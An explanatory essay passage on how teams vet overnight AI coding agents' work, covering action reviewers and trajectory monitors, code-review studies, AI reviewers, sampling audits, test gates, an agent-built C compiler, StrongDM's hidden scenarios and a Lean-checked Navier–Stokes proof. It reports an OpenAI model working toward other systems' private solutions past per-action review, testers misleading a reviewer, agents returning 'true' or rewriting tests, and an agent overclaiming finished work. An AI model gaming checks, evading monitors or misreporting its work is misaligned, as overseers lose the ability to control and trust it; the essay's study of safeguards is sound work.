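A reviewer can make a defensible decision about each action and still miss what the actions lead to together, as when OpenAI's long-running model worked its way toward other systems' private solutions. Auto-review is especially prone to this error because it receives only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto mode's reviewer receives the earlier actions, but its task is to decide whether the next one may run. After the incidents with its model, OpenAI argued that a safeguard must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

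A long sequence gives an ordinary reviewer several chances to notice something. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps that need review. If each step has an independent 40% chance of looking suspicious, the reviewer will stop at least one of them 92% of the time. If each has only a 2% chance, because it resembles routine work, that falls to about 10%. OpenAI's tests include an example of the easier case, where steps are more likely to look suspicious. Auto-review scored 96.1% on a hard monitoring benchmark that counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it.

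A trajectory monitor follows the whole run and is meant to catch plans whose individual steps look routine. OpenAI's version looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or the system. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who inspects the actions and decides whether to continue. The evidence for it is encouraging but limited. The new safeguards did better in OpenAI's replays of earlier incidents, but the model didn't always repeat its bad behavior in the replays, and several safeguards had changed at once.

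False alarms are more disruptive from such a monitor than from a reviewer of single actions. The agent can usually recover from a wrongly denied command with one retry, but a session wrongly paused at one in the morning stays idle until the user wakes up. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

When one agent gives part of its task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the first agent asks for appears authorized. Anthropic's automated reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while the instruction can still be compared with what the user said. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer checks everything that agent did. If something looks wrong, the first agent receives a warning along with the results.

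Neither company presents its reviewer as sufficient. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, since their own testers misled it, and that it isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. They recommend additional monitoring for that, including of the model's written reasoning. Reviewers that judge an action by the user's wishes are also weak when the user's own instruction is harmful, for instance because someone tricked the user into pasting it. In that case, Anthropic relies on limits to what the agent can reach.

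Anthropic also says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, but nobody is there to do that during an overnight run. The developer at the online shop can keep the password for the customer database out of the sandbox and have the agent write any database change as a script. At nine she reads the script and, if it is right, runs it herself.

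## What people catch when they read the changes afterwards

When the developer at the online shop reads the night's pull requests at nine, she is the last person who can stop a bad change before it is merged into the shop's code. Programmers were reading one another's changes, a practice called code review, long before agents wrote any. The main purpose of code review is to find defects, but it also spreads knowledge of the code through a team and makes somebody responsible for each change.

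*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft and classified 570 comments from real reviews. For 44% of the programmers, the top reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, and only five concerned security. Suggestions for tidier code were twice as common as comments about defects. The percentages don't show how many defects the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many there were.

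Programmers also said that they learned from reading other people's changes, and managers valued that nobody could alter the code secretly. Responsibility matters even more when an agent is the author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom trusted AI-written pull requests less at first than those written by people. When judging AI-written pull requests, respondents gave particular weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had instructed the agent. The study concludes that reviewers want a person who is clearly accountable for the code.

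### How size and speed affect reading

The classic measurements come from a 2000s study at Cisco, the network equipment maker, analyzed by SmartBear, which sells code review software. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the number of defects found per line dropped sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines, so SmartBear advised against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once. A blog post by Conley, a programmer, quotes the study's finding that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Dr. Dobb's reports that reviewers' effectiveness fell steeply after about an hour.

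The result on size may reflect how fast reviewers find defects. Conley noticed that they seemed to find defects at a steady hourly rate, whatever they were reading. Dr. Dobb's puts that rate at about 15 an hour. At that rate, an hour's review would find 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change and 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line change, even if the reviewers were equally alert. The study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so its data can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Still, a reviewer with a fixed amount of time finds a smaller share of the defects in a larger change.

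### Why a night's work is harder to review

Agents working overnight can produce far more code than a person can read carefully in a morning. A developer who finds 11 pull requests of 200 lines each needs five and a half hours to read them at 400 lines an hour. By the last few, she may be approving diffs as inattentively as people approve permission prompts.

A reviewer also has to work out why the code looks the way it does. Agents make most of the decisions about how to do a task, so a diff contains many choices that no person made or explained. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) says AI-written code is harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent". Others complain of exhaustion. People who post opinions online may have stronger feelings than most, but Bacchelli and Bird had already found that understanding a change was the main difficulty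 in reviewing human work. They also found that this understanding mattered more for finding defects than for any other purpose of review.

At Microsoft, reviewers who didn't understand a change often went to talk to its author. But an agent's session may have ended hours before anyone has a question. If a developer asks a new copy of the agent why the code rounds tax on each item instead of on the whole invoice, the copy can read the code and suggest a reason. It doesn't remember the decision, though, so the reason may be convincing but wrong. A log of the original run is better evidence, but it may contain a hundred actions.

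Reviews of AI-written code seem to take more discussion. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than human-written code. Only 2.3% of the conversations had a human as the first reviewer of AI-written code.

### How much people read

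In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written changes in public projects. They found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had only AI reviewers, which leaves about 16% with any human reviewer.

In projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A project can therefore show plenty of human review activity even though people are mostly instructing agents rather than judging the code.

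How often people review the changes also varies greatly between tools. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 merged pull requests from May and June, all in projects that belonged to an organization or had some public following. Of these, 44% had no recorded human reviewer. A person had reviewed 87.5% of the pull requests from Cursor's agents but only a third of those from Claude Code. The median Claude Code pull request was merged 25 minutes after it was opened, though the user may have read the code before that.

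### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is He, Agarwal and colleagues' *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

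To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they began using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected everybody at once, such as the target itself. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The study's main estimate is that individual AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5, but other versions of the calculation gave smaller effects.

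Over the same period, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only by half. The load per reviewer doubled, and the way the company reviewed code changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
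| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. People left written comments on about 65 of these, up from 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Unlike the estimate of output, these are company-wide trends with no comparison group, so they show how review changed as AI use spread, but not how much of the change AI caused. The company also began approving some changes automatically late in the period.

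When people reviewed AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other changes that month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. The company kept up with the volume by sending a smaller share of changes to human reviewers rather than by having them read faster.

### What the flat revert rate means

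The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human reading declined. Reverts undo earlier changes, usually because those changes caused trouble. If human reading had been stopping many serious faults, reverts should have become more common.

One interpretation is that the company lost almost nothing by giving up human review, because people had been catching very little. They were already approving half of all pull requests without comment, and Bacchelli and Bird's results suggest that many of the comments they did write would have been about tidiness.

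A flat revert rate is what one would expect if human reading were useless, but also if it were useful and something else had partly replaced it. Suppose that only reviews with written comments catch defects, and that each catches half of those present. When the share of changes with these reviews falls from 39% to 21%, the share of all defects that get through rises from 80.5% to 89.5%, a relative increase of only 11%. The spread of automated review would cancel that increase if the AI reviewers caught just 15% of the defects in the changes they covered. Better coding models could also have offset it.

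Alternatively, most of the damage may not show up in reverts. A team reverts a change when someone notices a problem soon and can remove the change cleanly. If newer work depends on the change, the team is more likely to write a fix. He and colleagues found that AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without the company's bug records, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

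A test for follow-up repairs showed that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. But the test couldn't link a fix to the files that needed it, and it missed repairs by colleagues and faults that took longer to surface. It also couldn't detect security holes that nobody had found yet, since these lead to neither a revert nor a fix.

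He et al. take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but I think they show only that the company's code didn't start failing in obvious ways.

 

A company could measure what human reviewers catch by having people review a random sample of changes, then comparing the faults that surface over the following year in the reviewed and unreviewed changes.

### Duplicated code and polite reviewers

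Some damage, such as duplicated code, rarely leads to a revert. Suppose the online shop already has a function that calculates tax on discounted orders, and the agent writes a second one under another name. Both give the right answer, so nothing fails. When the tax rate changes, a developer updates only the function she knows about, and some invoices are wrong again.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how often this might happen. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists even if their text differs. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every existing one and recorded the closest match:

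redundancy = the highest value of cos(v(f), v(g)) over all new functions f and existing functions g

Here v(f) is the list of numbers for f, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. The score measures similarity rather than quantity, so these averages don't mean that agents wrote nearly twice as much duplicate code. All 617 pull requests in this part of the study came from one project, crewAI, so the gap may differ elsewhere. More traditional measures, such as code complexity, hardly differed between agents and people.

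Huang and colleagues also used a model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. A practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* similarly complains that reviewers approve code faster when it "looks professional".

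Huang and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers of the most redundant changes had noticed the duplication, so the tone of the reviewers' comments doesn't show that they missed it. People may simply see no point in getting angry at a machine. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* overstates the study's findings when it cites them as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, since the study measured the tone of comments, not willingness to approve.

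GitHub's practical advice is still sound. GitHub advises reviewers to search the project for an existing equivalent of every new helper function, and to follow the most important path through the change from input to output instead of scanning everything. The routine takes ten minutes per pull request. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about 67 lines in that time, so on larger changes they have to choose what to read.

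### Losing track of the code

Someone who reads less of the code learns less about it, which makes later reviews worse. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper and more likely to reveal subtle defects.

Writing code through an agent seems to have a similar effect on its user. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot and had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent helped students finish the first task, but they understood their code less well and were not prepared to extend it without the agent. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Students still preferred the agent, even though they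 were aware of the problem. Professional developers who know a system well may lose less understanding, but the students were present while the agent worked, unlike people who review an unattended agent's changes afterwards.

The people who understand a project best may also end up with more reviewing and less time to write code. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu and Poonacha K. (2025) found that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less after their projects began using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. If that continues, a project could come to depend on a few reviewers whose knowledge is slowly going out of date.

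### AI models as code reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every change without getting tired, but how many bugs it finds depends heavily on the model and the test. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 old pull requests, each known to have introduced a bug. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would have badly overestimated how many bugs it caught.

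Newer models do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were found later. The AI reviewers could explore the project's code but were not told that a bug existed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Each Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

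The bugs discovered after merging matter most here, because any human review of those changes had failed to stop them. Opus 5 found 64.2% of these, so it would have caught many but not all of the bugs that people let through.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows from the design of their test, in which half the bugs were found before merging and half afterwards. They credit people with all of the first half and none of the second, then add the 64.2% of the second half that the AI caught. They didn't measure what a developer would find if she read a night's work alongside an AI reviewer.

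The AI reviewers had some of the same weaknesses as people. They found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of work. Their detection also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large company codebases, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with nearly half in the open-source projects. Some reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions of the change, which is a particular risk overnight, when another agent has usually written the description.

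Finding a bug is only useful if somebody can pick it out from the other comments. Opus 5 produced about six findings per change, so 11 overnight pull requests would give the developer nearly 70. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the findings were wrong. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, which ended in November 2025, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. In 94% of the cases where an AI reviewed agent-written code, the reviewer was the same agent that had written it. An agent that misunderstood the task when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing.

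Faster reviews aren't necessarily better. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as the projects adopted AI reviewers. In many of the projects, reviews involving AI agents reached a decision sooner than reviews by people alone, but most combinations of people and AI showed more signs of poor process, such as overly large changes or reliance on a single reviewer. These signs suggest weaker reviews but don't measure how many bugs were missed.

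*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. Part of its evidence is that agents went from solving 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, to more than 70% by late 2025. But an agent repairing a reported bug is told what is wrong, while a reviewer has to work out whether a diff contains a bug. Yang and colleagues report better evidence for the argument, but they still recommend keeping people involved.

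### Reading a sample

A team that can't read every change can carefully audit a random sample to estimate how often the rest contain errors. Lijo (2026) explains in *Counting the Bandages* that the team needs about 3/q clean audits to claim with 95% confidence that the share of changes with an error is below q. Ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 clean audits, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. If the sample contains one error, the team needs about 473 audits to support the 1% claim.

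If an auditor checks 300 changes and finds no errors, that supports an error rate below 1% only if she would have caught every error. If she catches only half of them, it supports a rate below 2%. She also has to choose the changes at random from all the finished work, because she can't infer much about the rest from those that looked easy to read.

Sampling saves the most effort when there is a lot of work to sample from. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so 300 audits would cover about 4% of them. The developer at the online shop, with 11 a night, would have to read nearly everything for a month to reach 300.

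Whether a team can then stop reading depends on what an error costs. In Lijo's model, a defect takes κ minutes to find on average if it is present, R minutes to repair if someone finds it, and c minutes to deal with if nobody does. The first minute of checking has a chance of about q/κ of finding a defect, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is above

κ/(c − R)

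With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is 0.85%, and showing that an agent is below it takes 352 clean audits. But if an error in the shop's tax code takes 100 hours to sort out, the threshold falls to 0.08%. Showing that an agent is below that takes about 3,600 clean audits, or nearly a year of nights, so the developer should keep reading every change to the tax code.

An audit result also goes out of date quickly, because it applies to the model that did the work. The company in He and colleagues' study saw three major model releases in about five months. A new model may be better overall and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. The result also applies only to the kinds of task in the sample. Three hundred error-free corrections to web page layout are no evidence that an agent can safely restructure a database. And 300 changes don't count as 300 separate pieces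 of evidence if many come from the same night and build on one another, since a single early mistake could affect them all.

Sampling is weakest against errors that are rare and severe. Suppose one change in 100 contains a bug that costs $200 to fix, and one in 10,000 contains a bug that costs $200,000. The common bug costs an average of $2 per change and the rare one costs $20, but a sample of 300 changes has only a 3% chance of including the rare one. The developer can instead list the parts of the code where severe errors could occur, such as payments and customer records, read every change to those parts, and sample the rest.

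## Tests, type checks and proofs as conditions for accepting work

If the developer at the online shop reads only the changes to payments and customer records, plus a sample of the rest, most of the night's work enters the shop's code unread. The shop needs another way to decide whether to accept that work. One way is a machine-checked gate, which is an automatic check, such as a test or a type check, that a change must pass before a project accepts it.

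Gates avoid some of the weaknesses people have when reviewing large amounts of work. A test applies the same rule to the thousandth change as to the first, at any hour, and leaves a record of which version of the code passed. A team can also improve its gates over time by writing tests for bugs that get through, which every later change must then pass.

A check works as a gate only if failing it stops the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts these effective gates with advisory ones, which can record a rejection without stopping the work. It also distinguishes gates that fail because they did not run properly on the right version of the work from gates that ran but cannot tell good work from bad. An agent's own announcement that it has finished cannot replace a working gate. In 1,750 runs by four models, one model submitted work every time but had solved only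 44% of its tasks according to an outside check.

### What each kind of gate certifies

Suppose the agent writes a function that splits a discount among the items in an order in proportion to their prices. The shop needs this split because some items are taxed at a lower rate. The function takes the prices and the discount, all in cents, and returns each item's share.

A type check confirms, without running the code, that each value is of the declared kind. It would reject a version that supplied the discount as text instead of a number. An example test, like those the agent ran in the tax repair, checks the result for a chosen input. For items at $30 and $10 and a discount of $4, the shares should be $3 and $1. A function that divided the discount equally would return $2 for each and fail.

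Suppose the agent's function rounds each share to the nearest cent. It passes the type check and the example test. A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input, in this case that the shares add up to the discount. It generates hundreds of random inputs to look for an exception, and would soon try something like three $10 items with a $1 discount. The function returns 33 cents for each item, so the shares add up to 99 cents instead of $1.

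The agent fixes this by adding any leftover cent to the last item. The next gate runs last year's orders through both the new function and the shop's old billing program, which the accountants trust. The old program gives the leftover cent to the first item, so the results differ. The comparison reveals this even though nobody wrote a rule about leftover cents, but a person may have to decide which program is right.

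Static security analysis also examines the code without running it, looking for patterns that attackers can exploit. Suppose the function looks up a voucher code by pasting whatever the customer typed directly into a database command. A customer could type part of a command instead of a code, and the database would run it. The other gates would miss this because ordinary voucher codes still work. The analysis traces the text from the web form to the command and flags the flaw.

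A formal proof covers every possible input. Someone states a property in a logical language, and a program checks that each step of the argument for it follows from the rules. Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a discount across the items in an order in proportion to their prices, and tries to prove that the shares always add up to the discount. The proof fails for an order of free samples, because the function divides by the total price, which is zero. The agent handles that case separately, and the proof succeeds. Then a customer uses a $50 voucher on a $40 order. The shares add up to $50, as proved, but the invoice comes to minus $10 because nobody had specified that a discount can't exceed the price.

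Gradual release could catch that fault. The shop sends a small share of its orders through the new version, watches figures such as the number of negative invoices, and automatically returns to the old version if they get worse. Some customers will already have received a wrong invoice by then. Like a short test of an agent, a small trial can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 100 orders.

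| Gate | What a pass certifies | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Each value is of the declared kind | A discount in dollars where the function expects cents |
| Example test | The answer is right for the chosen inputs | A lost cent on three equal items |
| Property-based test | No generated input broke the rule | A leftover cent on the wrong item |
| Comparison with a reference | Both programs gave the same answers on the inputs tried | A mistake that the old program also makes |
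| Static security analysis | The code contains no dangerous pattern that the tool recognizes | A missing check on who may see an order |
| Formal proof | The stated property holds for every input | An oversized voucher, if nobody ruled it out |
| Gradual release | No measured figure got noticeably worse during the trial | A fault in one order in 100,000 |

### How many bad changes get through

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, 10% of them bad, and a gate catches 90% of the bad ones without stopping any good ones. The gate accepts 900 good changes and 10 bad ones, so about 1.1% of the accepted changes are bad. In general, if b is the share of changes that are bad, m the gate's miss rate and f its false alarm rate,

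bad share of accepted changes = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f))

False alarms hardly affect this result. A false alarm rate of 5% raises the share of accepted changes that are bad only from 1.1% to 1.2%, though the agent has to redo 45 good changes. The quality of the agent's work matters far more. With the same gate and no false alarms, 9.1% of accepted changes are bad if half of the agent's changes are bad, and 0.2% are bad if 2% of its changes are.

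If a second gate also caught 90% of bad changes and its errors were independent of the first gate's, it would catch nine of the remaining ten, and only 0.1% of accepted changes would be bad. Usually the second gate catches fewer, because the bad changes that passed the first gate are harder to catch than average. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad changes are obvious and both gates always catch them, while the other 20 are subtle and each gate has an even chance of catching each one. Each gate still catches 90% overall. But the ten that the first gate misses are all subtle, so the second catches only five of them, and 0.55% of accepted changes are bad.

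If the two gates' chances of missing a change, m₁ and m₂, vary from one change to the next, the share of bad changes that both miss is

average of m₁ × average of m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive when both gates tend to miss the same changes. In the example, the two gates together miss 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.04, or 5%, of bad changes. A weaker second gate can be the better choice if it catches obvious and subtle changes equally well. Even if it caught only 60% of bad changes, the two gates together would miss 4% instead of 5%. A second set of tests that the same agent wrote from the same misreading of the task would add little, because it would tend to miss the same changes as the first.

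These figures can help the developer decide what still needs reading. In the audit example based on Lijo's model, reading an ordinary change was worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of changes contained an error. The error rate is 1.1% after one gate, which is above that threshold, and 0.55% after both correlated gates, which is below it. For the shop's tax code the threshold was 0.08%, so changes would still be worth reading even after two independent gates, which would leave an error rate of 0.11%. The remaining faults are probably harder to find by reading, though, so this comparison may overstate the value of reading.

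The calculation also leaves out retries. When a change is rejected, the agent normally receives the error message and tries again until the change passes. If one in ten of the 90 rejected changes eventually passes while still bad, the project ends up with 19 bad changes in 1,000, or 1.9%, instead of 1.1%.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Few teams know what share of bad changes their tests catch. Mutation testing gives an indication. A tool makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a missing line. Each faulty copy is a mutant. The tool runs the tests on every mutant and counts how many fail at least one test. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them, and the score leaves them out:

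mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the tool makes 20 mutants of the discount function, one of which is equivalent to the original. If the example test detects 12 of the other 19, the score is 63%. If adding the property-based test raises the number to 17, the score is 89%. The two undetected mutants might both move the leftover cent to a different item, in which case the developer would know to add a test that checks which item receives it.

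Teams more often measure code coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. A test can run every line of the function without checking any result. It would reach 100% coverage but detect only the mutants that crash. This difference is especially important when an agent has written the tests and nobody has read them.

A mutation score of 89% doesn't mean the tests will catch 89% of an agent's mistakes. Mutants are small errors put into existing code, while some of the worst mistakes are omissions, such as the missing limit on vouchers. A team can supplement the mutants with real bugs that got through in the past. Mutation testing is also slow. If the tests take five minutes to run, 1,000 mutants take 83 hours of computing time, so mutating only the changed lines is more practical.

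### A compiler built against tests

In early 2026, 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler can build Linux for three families of processor.

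Each agent ran in a sandboxed container with permission checks off. It chose a task, merged its work with the others' and started again in a fresh session. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The agents would work toward whatever the tests measured, so Carlini thought it important that the tests be "nearly perfect". Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks.

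Linux was harder to use as a test than hundreds of small programs, because all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a trusted reference. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the compiled kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection, and if it failed, the script could switch more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug.

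The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections, including one from GCC, but did much worse on randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group developed the program generators Csmith and YARPGen, cites a test in which the compiler silently produced wrong instructions for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Csmith finds errors by comparing the behavior of two compiled versions of a program, while YARPGen predicts the right output itself. In most of the bugs, the compiler confused numbers that can be negative with numbers that can't.

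Regehr asked OpenAI's Codex to fix each bug that YARPGen found. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests found no more bugs, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 in 67,000 for the kind of program each tool generates. Both tools cover only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs in the rest.

Compilers written by people have bugs too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. But Regehr calls the Claude compiler's bugs surface-level mistakes of a kind the group had probably never found in GCC.

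The compiler also had weaknesses that the tests didn't measure. A compiler should reject programs that break the rules of C, and Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that this one fails to detect many such errors. A freely available set of tests for these rules could become another condition for accepting work. The programs it compiles also run slower than those GCC compiles with all optimizations off. Carlini couldn't fix several known limitations because new features and repairs often broke something else. The agents used Opus 4.6, and newer models would probably get further. Carlini, who used to test companies' security by attacking their products, worries about programmers releasing software that they have never personally verified.

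### StrongDM's rule against human review

The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, does not allow people to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. They were building software that manages users' permissions across connected services.

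For StrongDM's AI team, ordinary tests did not work well enough as a condition for accepting agents' work. Agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true", and they could rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective in traditional software.

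An AI model helps judge the results. StrongDM replaced the usual pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction, the share of runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working copies of outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. The copies also let the team test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the live services.

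The hidden scenarios are better than tests that an agent can edit, but these checks may share errors with the software they test. If an agent misunderstands how Okta withdraws an employee's access, the same mistake could appear in both the product and the copy of Okta, and the scenario would pass. StrongDM reduced this risk by requiring the copies to work with widely used client libraries, the published code that other programs use to connect to each service.

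An average is also a poor measure for security software. If one run in 1,000 let a former employee back into the company's files, satisfaction could still be 99.9%. A separate check would have to reject any version in which that happened even once. McCarthy reports no rate of defects or security incidents, so readers can't tell from the account how the results compare with those of a team that reads its code.

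The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer has room for improvement. Willison, who visited the team and was impressed, estimates this at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom* (2026) objects that the policy upsets how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

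### The Navier–Stokes proof

The strongest case for accepting work that nobody watched step by step comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, 88 hours after the first agents started.

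The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, or almost four working years. Instead, another of OpenAI's models spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how strange the method is.

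Someone who relies on the result still has to read the statement that Lean checked. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people must make sure this statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. The statement is far shorter than the proof. The one in OpenAI's published Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, corresponds to two of the four options in the official description of the problem from 2000. Few software projects have a goal that specialists wrote down so exactly, decades before the agents started work.

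Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking:

1. The editor shows that the kernel has accepted the theorem. The theorem may still rely on an earlier one with an unfinished proof.
2. A command lists every assumption behind the theorem. Only three standard ones should appear, and an unfinished proof shows up as an extra one.
3. A separate tool sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, in case some code added a theorem without a check.
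4. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool called Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, then checks outside the sandbox that it proves exactly that statement.

The reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends the fourth level when the stakes are high. OpenAI published instructions for checking its proof with Comparator.

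The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Ramana Kumar, who found the bug, used it in a fake proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Lean has several independent kernels because a disagreement between two of them can expose an error that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026). But according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the fake proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker, because of an unrelated bug in that checker. Two separately written checkers are unlikely to miss the same honest mistake, but someone who wants to get past both can look for a weakness in each.

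*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that people and AI models who read the fake proof could spot the cheat. Its author bet that within a year a false proof would get past such readers. OpenAI's files use a version of Lean released after the fix.

Some mathematicians already treat a completed check as a condition for publishing. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three results that had passed the Lean proof checker but held back a fourth because its check had not finished.

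OpenAI's staff guided the agents in the Navier–Stokes run. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents onto it from other problems and supplied them with the solution to a related one. They also used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper describes the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. The case shows that people can accept an answer without following how agents reached it, but it is weaker evidence of what agents can achieve without guidance.

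A proof check also covers only the finished work. Lean would have accepted the same proof if the agents had broken out of their sandbox to find it, so OpenAI still had to isolate and monitor them during the run.

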